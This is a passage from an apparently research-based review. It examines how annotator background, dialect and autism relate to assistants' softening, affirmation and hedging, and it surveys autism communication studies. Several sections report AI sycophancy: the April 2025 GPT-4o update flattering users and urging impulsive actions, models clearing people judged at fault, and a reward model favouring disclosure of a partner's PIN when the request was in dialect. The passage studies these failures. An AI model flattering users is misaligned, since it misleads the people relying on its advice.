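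Three people are too few to represent a country, and Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that their study is small. They report no tests of whether the differences between countries could be due to chance. Recruitment also differed by country. All three Americans were volunteers at the researchers' university, while the Dutch, Japanese, Mexican and Nigerian annotators were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.

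The replies also differ in content, not just style. In one conversation, a neighbour tells another about storm damage to their shared roof. The most direct reply is that the storm wrecked it, while the least direct begins "I'm not certain, but I've heard", which would be false if the speaker had seen the damage. Someone who rejects that reply may dislike its indirectness or object to misleading a neighbour. In another conversation, a boss comments on an employee's slides. The boss suggests that they "might benefit" from less text in the gentlest reply, but criticises them more severely in the harshest, calling them "horribly text-cluttered".

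Havaldar and colleagues then asked five language models to pick the reply that suited each culture. On average, the models chose an acceptable reply for 64 per cent of conversations for America and the Netherlands but only 49 per cent for India. The researchers take this as a sign that the models know Western norms best. But a reply counted as acceptable if it fell within a range based on the three annotators' choices. In the researchers' example, the range includes three of the five replies, so a random guess would be acceptable 60 per cent of the time. Ranges were also wider for countries whose annotators disagreed more, which made it easier for the models to pick an acceptable reply there.

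### Similar averages among 550 annotators

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that nationality made little difference. The researchers turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, only one of which showed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 chose the action they thought was better.

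Annotators from England and the United States both chose the assertive action 49 per cent of the time and the empathetic one 42 per cent of the time. For emotional regulation, the figures were 50 per cent for England and 46 per cent for the United States. Age made slightly more difference. People under 35 chose the empathetic action 47 per cent of the time, compared with 41 or 42 per cent in the older groups.

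These averages could hide larger disagreements. The researchers wrote the dilemmas so that sometimes one action would seem better and sometimes the other, and overall choices split roughly evenly. Two groups could disagree about every dilemma and still both choose the assertive action half the time. Comparing the groups on each dilemma would reveal more, though with ten judgements per dilemma the results would be noisy. Also, most of the annotators were from the US and UK, which have much in common.

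The larger gap was between people and models. When the ten annotators were evenly divided, a model asked the same question repeatedly gave its most common answer more than 90 per cent of the time on average. Models also sometimes favoured the answer that a clear majority of annotators had rejected. In one dilemma, a manager frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Nine in ten annotators advised the manager to hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it and praised "authentic vulnerability". According to Taubenfeld and colleagues, models tend to encourage emotional expression where people favour composure. That tendency does not match the average preference of this mostly American and British pool, so it may have come from other annotators or another source, such as the company's instructions.

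All of these choices concern what to advise rather than how to phrase it, and an annotator who recommends hiding one's feelings may still want to receive that advice gently.

### Reward models and African American Language

Researchers can also give a reward model the same content in two dialects and see which version it scores higher. African American Language, which many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, has its own grammar and pronunciation. For example, speakers can leave out "is" where mainstream American English requires it.

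In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They translated the texts into African American Language using rules that changed grammar and spelling. The reward models picked the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often on average in the translated versions. One question asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model favoured a refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but favoured the answer "1234" after the translation removed "is".

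When the question was in African American Language, all 17 models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than the same answers in African American Language, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. An assistant trained with these models would learn to reply in mainstream English whichever dialect the user wrote in.

Human-written texts gave a less consistent result. Mire and colleagues used reward models to score 2,365 texts in African American Language, mostly tweets, alongside versions that people had rewritten in mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the originals higher, and two showed no clear difference. The translated answers may therefore have scored lower partly because they sounded unnatural. In an earlier test, speakers of the dialect had rated translations with altered spelling at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the test on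 human-written texts was also strange, because the reward models had to score them as answers to a blank question.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found no consistent penalty for African American English in ten other reward models. The study put reasoning problems in both mainstream and African American English and kept the answer the same. On average, the models gave higher scores when algorithm problems were in mainstream English and when logic or planning problems were in African American English. Mathematics problems showed no clear difference. All the effects were small, at most 0.25 standard deviations, and every model's preference changed direction with the type of problem. One model from the research institute Ai2 favoured mainstream English in the version built on a base Llama model, but African American English in the version built after instruction tuning.

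| Test | What changed dialect | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mire and colleagues | The answer | Machine-translated | All 17 models preferred mainstream English |
| Mire and colleagues | A text with no question | Human-written, mostly tweets | Six preferred mainstream English, nine the dialect |
| Elle | The question | Reasoning problems | Direction changed with the task and model |

The results disagree partly because the two studies changed different things. Preference pairs determine only the difference in reward between answers to the same question. Elle compared the score of one answer under two differently worded questions, and the training data do not determine that difference. Some of the gaps may therefore be arbitrary, which would help explain why they change direction.

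Such gaps would also have little effect on an assistant, which learns from how answers to the same question compare. If every answer to a question in African American English scored lower, their order would not change, whereas lower scores for answers written in the dialect would teach the assistant to avoid such answers. The test by Mire and colleagues is therefore more informative about which conversational style an assistant learns, even though its texts are artificial.

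Elle also adapted a method that Christian and colleagues had used for whole words, scoring fragments of words on their own as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Fragments found only in dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than ones found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate". This rules out a simple dislike of dialect vocabulary. But neither fragment is a sensible answer to the question, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would score a whole reply.

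None of this identifies the annotators' backgrounds. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the datasets behind these reward models, so a low score may come from the dialect's rarity in the data or from another source described earlier, such as pretraining. Even a preference for mainstream English would not show that the annotators were White. Mire and colleagues cite other research in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. People may not want an assistant to talk as they do, and this could apply to bluntness too. Someone who speaks bluntly to friends may still like gentle answers from an assistant, or the reverse.

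### Whether opinions pass from annotators to models

Survey opinions are easier than style to match to groups, because pollsters record who gave each answer. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score every option in 493 questions from American opinion polls, then converted each model's scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

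How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. The ranking of groups from closest to furthest match was more consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Prompting a model to take a particular group's perspective did not overcome these biases.

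Most of the annotators for InstructGPT and Anthropic's early dataset had degrees, which suggests that the data was not labelled by Southerners without degrees. The method itself may favour groups whose members disagree with one another. When a reward model gives all the options similar scores, converting those scores produces nearly equal percentages, which most resemble the answers of a divided group. Groups with more extreme political views, whose members probably agree with one another more, were among the worst matched. The consistent ranking might therefore reflect how divided each group was as well as what it believed.

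A more direct test is to train models on labels from different countries. In a small experiment with PRISM, researchers took about 600 preference pairs from participants in each of four countries, the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They used only conversations on neutral subjects, so the pairs contained no obvious political opinions. They used DPO to train a copy of a small Qwen model on each country's pairs, and compared each copy's answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries.

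No model reliably came closest to the opinions of the country whose people had supplied its labels, although each should have if the labels carried opinions. The American and British models matched their own countries slightly better than the others, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Chilean and Mexican models matched theirs slightly worse. All four differences were within the margin of error. Every model, including the Chilean and Mexican ones, was closest to American and British opinion, which suggests that the models' opinions came mainly from pretraining.

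The researchers found only slight differences in style between the two models. Of 22 measures, only three differed reliably. The American model's text had more colons and a more varied vocabulary, and the British model's text had more questions. A classifier that used all 22 measures could tell the two models' texts apart only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Even the three reliable differences might not come from national taste, because PRISM's participants mostly wrote their own prompts and the two models were therefore also trained on different conversations.

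This is weak evidence that opinions never transfer. The Qwen model was tiny by current standards, with only half a billion parameters, and a few hundred pairs may be too few to override its pretraining. But the experiment is well designed to separate the effect of annotators from that of pretraining, because all four models started out identical. It would be much more informative with larger models trained on different groups' labels for the same answers.

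### The missing comparison of autistic and non-autistic annotators

None of these studies separates autistic from non-autistic annotators. Researchers could adapt the studies' designs to test whether the two groups prefer different conversational styles. They would give both groups the same instructions and the same pairs of answers, with the answers in each pair differing only in indirectness, affirmation or hedging.

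The job-letter test outlined earlier could supply one set of answers. Combining its three changes (with or without praise, with or without a polite hedge, and with the verdict stated or implied) produces eight answers that give the same advice. The researchers would need many such sets, on subjects from code to bereavement, because a person may want different styles for different problems.

For the polite hedge, annotators should see both the letter and the CV, so that they know the repetition is real. Otherwise, someone who rejects "seems to" might be objecting to an assistant that sounds unsure, as in the roof example.

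The groups should also be similar in age, education, gender, country and first language, or a difference in their preferences might have nothing to do with autism. Each person should judge some pairs twice, on different days, with the order of the answers reversed, in line with the stability checks of Ghafouri and colleagues.

The number of people matters more than the number of ratings for detecting a difference between groups. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one group chooses the softer answer 70 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, and that individuals typically differ from their group's average by 20 percentage points. If each person judges 40 pairs, researchers would need about 70 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If they treated every rating as independent, as in the politeness study, nine people per group would seem enough, and they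 might mistake the tastes of a few individuals for those of a neurotype.

In the same example, neurotype would account for only about 6 per cent of the variation between people. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the blunter group would prefer more bluntness than the other about 64 per cent of the time. A real difference between the groups could therefore justify including both in an annotator pool but still predict poorly what any one user wants. Researchers should report both the gap between the groups and the spread within each.

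They should also ask, after some of the answers, whether the letter is ready to send. Researchers have asked non-autistic observers to rate conversations involving autistic people, but ratings of speakers can't show how an autistic reader interprets an assistant's answer. Autistic and non-autistic readers might like the soft answer equally, even if one group more often concludes that the letter is ready. Preference labels would not show this difference, so a developer relying on them would never learn that some readers had missed the assistant's verdict.

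## How released assistants soften, affirm and hedge

Annotators' choices are only one influence on a released assistant, so its replies are better evidence of what users receive than of whose norms produced them. An assistant may soften its criticism but state doubtful facts without hedging, so researchers need to measure softening, affirmation and hedging separately.

### Softened feedback

Zhao and Hawkins asked both people and language models to give someone feedback on a presentation, song or other piece of work. Each scenario gave the speaker's true opinion as a rating from zero to three hearts. Most also gave the speaker a goal, which was to be informative, kind or both. In the first experiment, the speaker chose one of eight replies, such as "It was bad" or "It wasn't terrible".

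The larger models mostly made the same choices as people. When the aim was to be both informative and kind about poor work, people and the best open model both preferred "It wasn't terrible" to "It was bad". When the only aim was to inform, people often called bad work bad, but models sometimes kept the softened wording.

In the second experiment, 156 people and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote replies in their own words. The researchers sorted the replies by Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies, using language models for a first pass and checking the results by hand. Both groups gave more compliments and other friendly touches as the work got better. But people tended to drop hedges and indirect phrasing when the work was good, while the models kept using them.

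This habit could lead people to infer a criticism that isn't there. Someone who hears "I think this could be a strong letter" may wonder why the speaker didn't just call it strong. Zhao and Hawkins raise this risk but don't test what readers infer.

Another 156 people compared human and model replies, and picked the model's 66 per cent of the time. The models did best when the aim was to inform (72 per cent) and worst when the scenario set no aim (58 per cent). The replies people picked and the ones they rejected used a similar mix of politeness strategies, and a classifier could tell the two groups apart only 54 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't show that people liked the hedging. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that people ignored the stated opinion and aim and picked whatever sounded nicer.

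The experiments were all in English, and researchers working in other languages have since studied different questions. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) varied how politely users wrote in English, Hindi and Spanish. Polite prompts improved the quality of answers by up to 11 per cent, but the best style of prompt depended on the language and the model. The team did not measure how much the assistants softened their replies, so it remains unclear whether models also hedge their praise in Hindi or Spanish.

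In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) put 600 questions about problems with friends, family, partners and colleagues to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one condition, the model answered in one of 12 languages other than English, and the researchers translated its answer into English. In the other, it answered in English while posing as a native speaker of that language.

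The posed answers were generally more direct, while the translated ones were more formal and more attentive to the other person's feelings. One question was about a boyfriend who answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5 suggested telling him "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack" when it answered in Korean, but suggested demanding that he take responsibility when it posed as a Korean speaker. When the models had to choose between courses of action, they also favoured confrontation more often when posing.

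Won and Hu stress that these results are not evidence of how real speakers of these languages talk. Translation may also have changed the tone of some answers. Still, both conditions used the same models, trained on the same labels, so training on those labels had not fixed the models at a single level of directness.

### Affirmation compared with people's answers

Cheng and colleagues found more validation and indirect language in preferred answers. They also applied the same measures to eight models' replies to 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered for earlier studies.

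| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user or shows empathy | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection, not a change to the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the premise of the question | 90% | 60% |

GPT-4o used indirect language in 98 per cent of its answers, compared with 80 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 55 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The phrase "might help" appeared in 37 per cent of GPT-4o's answers. Yet in the eight-reply task of Zhao and Hawkins, GPT-4o's choices with no stated aim had a correlation of 0.99 with its choices when the aim was to inform. The model therefore looks frank in that task but soft in the first test, perhaps because the first test lets it add words of its own or asks more personal questions.

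Cheng and colleagues also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the top comment held the poster at fault, models cleared the poster 42 per cent of the time on average. They also blamed about a quarter of the posters whom the top comment had cleared. Gemini 1.5 Flash rarely cleared a poster whom the top comment held at fault, but when it had to give a one-word verdict, it blamed 47 per cent of those whom the top comment had cleared. A model can therefore affirm people less often because it blames them more readily, not because it judges better.

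Reddit's verdicts are also an imperfect standard, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, because they come from strangers in one community. A test that depends less on them is to describe the same conflict from each side and check whether the assistant clears both parties. Klem and Peters (2026) did this with 1,000 conflicts in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. When they used DeepSeek-V4-Flash through its API, the programming interface for developers, it cleared both sides 82 per cent of the time. The only possible answers were that the writer was or was not at fault, so clearing both sides may sometimes have been reasonable because nobody had behaved badly.

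*FIGS* (2026), a newer test of sycophancy, points out that the measure of reassurance counts any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. Replies written to avoid everything the earlier measures penalise passed those measures, but most failed the newer test's own check for appropriate validation. The gap of 76 to 22 per cent is therefore good evidence that models reassure more than these human advisers did, but not that most of the reassurance was undeserved.

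Sycophancy figures are lower when the definition requires undeserved agreement. Anthropic reported in 2026, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance contained sycophancy. The rate was 25 per cent for conversations about relationships and 38 per cent for those about spirituality. Anthropic's automatic classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. An assistant could meet those standards and still begin most replies with sympathy.

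### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented sudden change in an assistant's manner began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI completed the release the next day. By 27 April, it realised that the new version was flattering users, and also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it trains each update with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the result.

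The April update combined changes to how OpenAI handled user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably added to the sycophancy by favouring agreeable answers.

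A made-up example shows how a modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 1 higher. If the ratings have a weight of 0.4, the frank answer leads by 0.1. If their weight rises to 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. With β at 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the formula used earlier gives a flattering share of 27 per cent in the first case and 73 per cent in the second.

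OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the new version from launching. Its automated test results looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision.

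Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat personality problems as a reason to delay them.

The flattery in this episode probably came from the ratings of ChatGPT's users rather than those of hired annotators. The users had no instructions on what to reward and were often rating replies about their own lives. OpenAI's explanation remains tentative because the company changed several things at once and did not publish separate results for each. It also did not explain what its primary reward signal consisted of, so the episode cannot show that hired annotators disliked flattery.

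Later models praise users less openly. Klem and Peters describe research by Kirgis and colleagues that scored the intensity of praise and sycophancy in 20-turn conversations, with a maximum of 3. Through the API, GPT-4o averaged 1.98 and GPT-5 averaged 0.77. But Klem and Peters still found sycophancy in 82 per cent of their tests of ChatGPT-5.3 in the ChatGPT app, using measures that include softer habits such as indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

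### A preference for less human-like replies

*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) found that people prefer assistants that sound less like a person, which suggests that they don't simply like warmth. The paper's score, HumT, uses an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" rather than "It said". "I love you!" scores high, and a string of code scores low.

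In five preference datasets, including PRISM, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers were between 1 and 4 per cent less human-like than the rejected ones. Greetings in PRISM appeared to be an exception, but the difference was not statistically significant. PRISM's participants showed no differences in this preference by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

These differences are small, and quality may explain some of them. In the published examples, a human-like answer often comes from a weak model that offers help without giving any, or says it is 30 years old. For a fairer test, the researchers trained a small Llama model to sound less human-like and asked people to compare its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. People preferred the less human-like answer for 40 per cent of prompts and the original for 36 per cent, a difference that chance could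 explain.

Comments from these annotators show disagreement that a single score hides. Some liked the original for being "friendly" and "engaging", while others found it too friendly. One objected that an AI cannot feel anything and so should not imply that it is sorry. Others preferred the less human-like answers because they were shorter and more informative.

HumT also measures closeness more than warmth. Across the datasets, it correlated at 0.87 with language typical of friends and partners, but only at 0.45 with warm language. PRISM's preferred answers were 6 per cent less socially close than the rejected ones but only 1 per cent less warm. This helps to reconcile the HumT results with the finding that preferred answers to personal questions contained more emotional validation, since a sentence such as "It's natural to feel anxious about this" can validate a user's feelings without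 sounding like a close friend.

### Polite hedges and admissions of ignorance

Zhao and Hawkins's feedback task comes close to isolating polite hedges. The scenario given to the model specifies exactly how much the speaker liked the work, so a hedge on a three-heart rating cannot express doubt about the speaker's opinion. Measuring whether a model admits ignorance requires a different test, with questions it may be unable to answer.

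Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a company that compares AI models, asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model does not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In autumn 2026, when Google's Gemini 4 Argon lacked the answer to a question, it guessed wrongly 4 per cent of the time and otherwise declined to answer. The rate of wrong guesses was 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gives 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google at first released the more cautious Gemini models only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

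The hallucination rate does not measure how often a user receives a wrong answer, because it leaves out the questions that a model gets right. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and is unaffected when a model declines. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with 68 per cent right and a net score of 46, got about 22 per cent wrong and declined or partly answered the other 10. That implies a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent, higher than either OpenAI model's. Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, must have got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

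Preference data penalizes hedges, so we would expect a high rate if training with reward models had led assistants to avoid hedging facts. These scores cannot establish the cause, but Google's low rates do show that a highly capable model need not guess.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether the wording of hedges tracks confidence in 13 models. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the extra answers contradicted that sentence. Fewer contradictions meant higher confidence. For each hedge, such as "I think", they then averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that used it, separately for each of 11 sets of questions.

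Within one set of questions, a phrase's average predicted the model's confidence fairly well, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Much of the apparent consistency in how most models ranked the phrases came from sentences without any hedge. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings on different sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

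A user may therefore learn something from whether an assistant hedges, but little from which hedge it uses, such as "perhaps" or "it is likely". This result may not apply to ordinary conversation, because Liu and Cohan told the models to mark their uncertainty.

### What an assistant's manner shows about its annotators

Klem and Peters mainly tested whether an assistant behaves the same in its public app as through its API. They sent the same 1,000 Reddit posts, all from people whom the community had judged at fault, to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both. All four softened criticism or guidance more often in the app. The share of such replies was 31 percentage points higher in the app for Claude, and the odds of one were roughly four times as high for ChatGPT. The difference was much smaller for DeepSeek.

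Other habits did not all move in the same direction. Gemini accepted users' framing slightly less often in its app than through the API. DeepSeek cleared both sides of a conflict 43 per cent of the time in its app, about half its API rate. Klem and Peters suggest that the apps' extra instructions may explain the general increase in softening, but they could not see or vary those instructions. The GPT-4o episode makes this explanation plausible, since OpenAI reported that a new system prompt had quickly reduced much of the harm before the company restored the old model.

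An estimate of annotators' taste for softness would therefore be higher if it were based on the apps rather than the APIs. Even API output reflects more than annotators' labels, since OpenAI's reward signals, for example, also depend on its written specification.

Comparing a model before and after preference training rules out some of these alternatives. Zhao and Hawkins included four open models in both base and tuned versions. If tuning had made kindness the default, it should have made a model's choices with no stated aim more like its choices when told to be kind. In three of the four pairs, including the two largest, they became less alike. For Llama 3.1 70B, the resemblance fell from 0.57 to 0.53, while the resemblance to its choices when told to be informative rose from 0.58 to 0.75.

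This is only weak evidence against the idea that tuning softens models. If tuning had softened a model's informative replies too, the comparison would miss the change. Tuning usually also includes written demonstrations, as it did in the research on overused words.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky made a cleaner comparison while developing their less human-like model. As a control, they took a Llama model that its maker had already tuned and trained it further with DPO on 500 ordinary preference pairs, chosen without regard to tone. Its replies became less human-like. The added pairs were the only change, so they must have caused the shift, though the annotators may have been rewarding brevity or accuracy rather than tone.

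The same researchers found assistants' replies more human-like than ordinary web text, and attributed this to training after pretraining. If both findings hold more widely, assistants' friendly manner may come less from preference pairs than from the demonstrations and instructions that companies write. A developer could test whether this is true of softness by asking copies of a model saved just before and just after preference training to review the same job letter, with the same request and no system prompt. Any difference between the replies would show what preference training had added.

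## What experiments on autistic and non-autistic communication found

Nobody has yet compared autistic and non-autistic annotators, but psychologists have studied how the two groups talk to each other and how outsiders judge their conversations. Most of this research tests competing explanations of why conversations between the two groups often go wrong.

The older explanation is that autistic people miss what others mean because they have a deficit in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, feel and intend. In *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, Milton (2012), an autistic sociologist, replied that the misunderstanding is mutual. He called this the double empathy problem and defined it as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". In other words, two people with different outlooks fail to understand each other, and the failure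 gets worse the more their outlooks differ.

Milton claims that people create the unspoken meaning of a social situation as they interact, so there is no single correct reading for an autistic person to miss. Non-autistic people are also bad at guessing what autistic people think and feel, and may persist even when told they are wrong. But because they regard their own way of interacting as normal, they tend to blame the other person for misunderstandings. Milton accepts that autistic people often lack insight into non-autistic culture, but suggests that many understand it better than non-autistic people understand autistic people, because autistic people have to live in non-autistic culture.

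The essay is a few pages of theory and reports no experiment, but later researchers drew predictions from it. Crompton, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Neurotype-Matching, but Not Being Autistic, Influences Self and Observer Ratings*, contrasted two explanations. If autistic people have a deficit, two non-autistic people should get on best, a mixed pair less well, and two autistic people worst, since both have the deficit. If the trouble comes from a mismatch, both kinds of matched pair should get on well and the mixed pair should do worst.

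### Passing on a story

Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, using a version of the party game in which people pass a message down a line. They put 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. A researcher read the first person in each chain a story about a bear's surreal adventure, containing 30 details, and each person retold it to the next.

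On average, people in the autistic chains passed on 12.96 details and people in the non-autistic chains 12.40, but people in the mixed chains passed on only 8.92. This result matches the double empathy prediction, and the experiment became one of the main pieces of evidence for it.

The mixed chains fell behind mostly at the first retelling. In the researchers' regression, the first person in a mixed chain passed on between 14 and 15 details, compared with about 20 in a non-autistic chain. By the eighth person, the gap had shrunk to between one and two details. The researchers say information decayed faster in the mixed chains, but going by their figures, these chains lost fewer details per step.

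Every mixed chain began with a non-autistic person, so three non-autistic people account for that early gap. They may have remembered the story poorly. The researchers also suggest that they may have felt anxious, or simplified the story because they knew their listener was autistic. To allow for the poor start, the researchers recalculated each score as a share of what the first person had passed on. The mixed chains still did worse, averaging 52 per cent, against 59 for the non-autistic chains and 64 for the autistic ones. But people can't pass on details they never heard, so one forgetful person lowers every later score in the chain. Yet the statistical tests treated all 72 people as independent, although there were only three chains of each kind.

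Many of the same researchers then ran a much larger version with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, reported in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025). They registered their predictions and analysis in advance. They used chains of six, added a factual passage, and started half the mixed chains with an autistic person. They told about two-thirds of participants whether the others in their chain were autistic. Their analysis accounted for related scores within a chain.

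Autistic and non-autistic chains again did not differ overall in how much they passed on. The earlier finding that mixed chains passed on less did not hold up, because they did as well as the others. For the fictional story, the data were about eight times more probable under a model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it, and for the factual passage they were 125 times more probable. Unexpectedly, autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, though the difference only just reached statistical significance.

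Crompton, Foster and colleagues suggest that their more varied sample may have hidden an effect of neurotype, since people also differed in age, gender and ethnicity. The participants were also younger than those in the first experiment, so the autistic ones may have done more masking (hiding autistic traits to fit in). These explanations are possible, but the larger experiment is better evidence than the smaller one. Its results are hard to reconcile with either theory, since the deficit account predicts that two autistic people will do badly together and Milton's predicts that mixed pairs will.

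The researchers wrote the bear story to contain nothing inherently social, and listeners only had to remember what someone told them, so neither experiment has much to do with hints or tact.

### Rapport and reading emotions

Because people can exchange information accurately and still dislike the conversation, the 72 people in the first set of chains also rated their rapport with each partner after three tasks: retelling the story, building a tower from spaghetti and modelling clay, and making animal shapes from a puzzle. They rated ease, enjoyment, success, friendliness and awkwardness, for a maximum total of 500.

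Crompton, Sharp and colleagues found the highest rapport in non-autistic pairs, then autistic pairs, then mixed pairs. The average rapport score was 407 in matched pairs and 351 in mixed pairs. Autistic and non-autistic people both gave lower ratings when their partner was of the other neurotype. The mixed group had 12 of each, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between autistic and non-autistic people's ratings.

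The larger study reproduced only part of this. Storytellers in non-autistic chains rated rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. Among listeners, the gaps were 22 and 21 points, and the second fell just short of significance. In their discussion, Crompton, Foster and colleagues write that people preferred learning from someone of the same neurotype. But listeners in autistic chains rated rapport less than two points higher than listeners in mixed chains, so the figures support that statement only for non-autistic people.

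Some of the lower rapport in autistic pairs may come from how people use the rating scale. In the 2020 data, autistic participants gave lower ratings than non-autistic ones whatever their partner's neurotype. The behaviors that accompany good rapport also seem to differ between the groups. *Communication in Autistic Adults* (de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025), a review of recent research, describes an experiment on eye contact and the small sounds, such as "mm-hm", that listeners make to show they are following. More of these behaviors went with higher rapport in non-autistic pairs but lower rapport in autistic pairs. *Social motor synchrony and interactive rapport in autistic, non-autistic, and mixed-neurotype dyads* (2025) similarly reports that moving in time with a partner matters more to rapport among non-autistic people.

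In larger groups, the discomfort may fall mainly on autistic people. Simply Psychology's *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* summarises an experiment in which overall rapport did not differ reliably between matched and mixed groups. But autistic people reported less rapport as more non-autistic people joined, while non-autistic people's ratings stayed about the same. That would fit Milton's remark that non-autistic people have little need to notice the problem.

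Other researchers have tested whether non-autistic people can read autistic people's feelings. In an empathic accuracy task, someone films themselves describing an emotional event, then rates how they felt from moment to moment. Viewers watch the film and rate how they think the person felt, and researchers measure how closely the two sets of ratings agree.

Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, gave this task to 81 adults from the general population, without telling them that two of the four narrators were autistic. For happy stories, viewers' ratings correlated at 0.87 with those of the non-autistic narrators and at 0.78 with those of the autistic narrators. For sad stories, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.86. There was no reliable difference for anger, fear or neutral stories. Viewers' ratings therefore matched those of the autistic narrators slightly less closely,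 but still quite well. With only two narrators in each group, the gap could reflect differences between individuals rather than autism.

Viewers with more autistic traits did not read the autistic narrators better than other viewers did, as they should have if a shared outlook helps. Cheang and colleagues review earlier research with similar results. Non-autistic people were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than in photographs of non-autistic ones, but autistic viewers were just as poor at reading the autistic faces. In another experiment, people made animated triangles act out states of mind such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers did better with animations by non-autistic people, whereas autistic viewers did equally well with both. These results support Milton's claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people, but they do not show that autistic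 people are especially good at reading one another.

Knowing that a speaker is autistic also seems to help viewers recognize his emotions. Rum, Genzer and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person*, showed 99 non-autistic students a short film of an autistic man describing a relationship that had ended. Half saw an introduction in which he said he was autistic. These students identified his emotions more accurately than the others did, but they were no better at following his mood from second to second. The experiment included no non-autistic storyteller, so it can't show whether being autistic made him harder to read.

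### The case against the theory, and the replies

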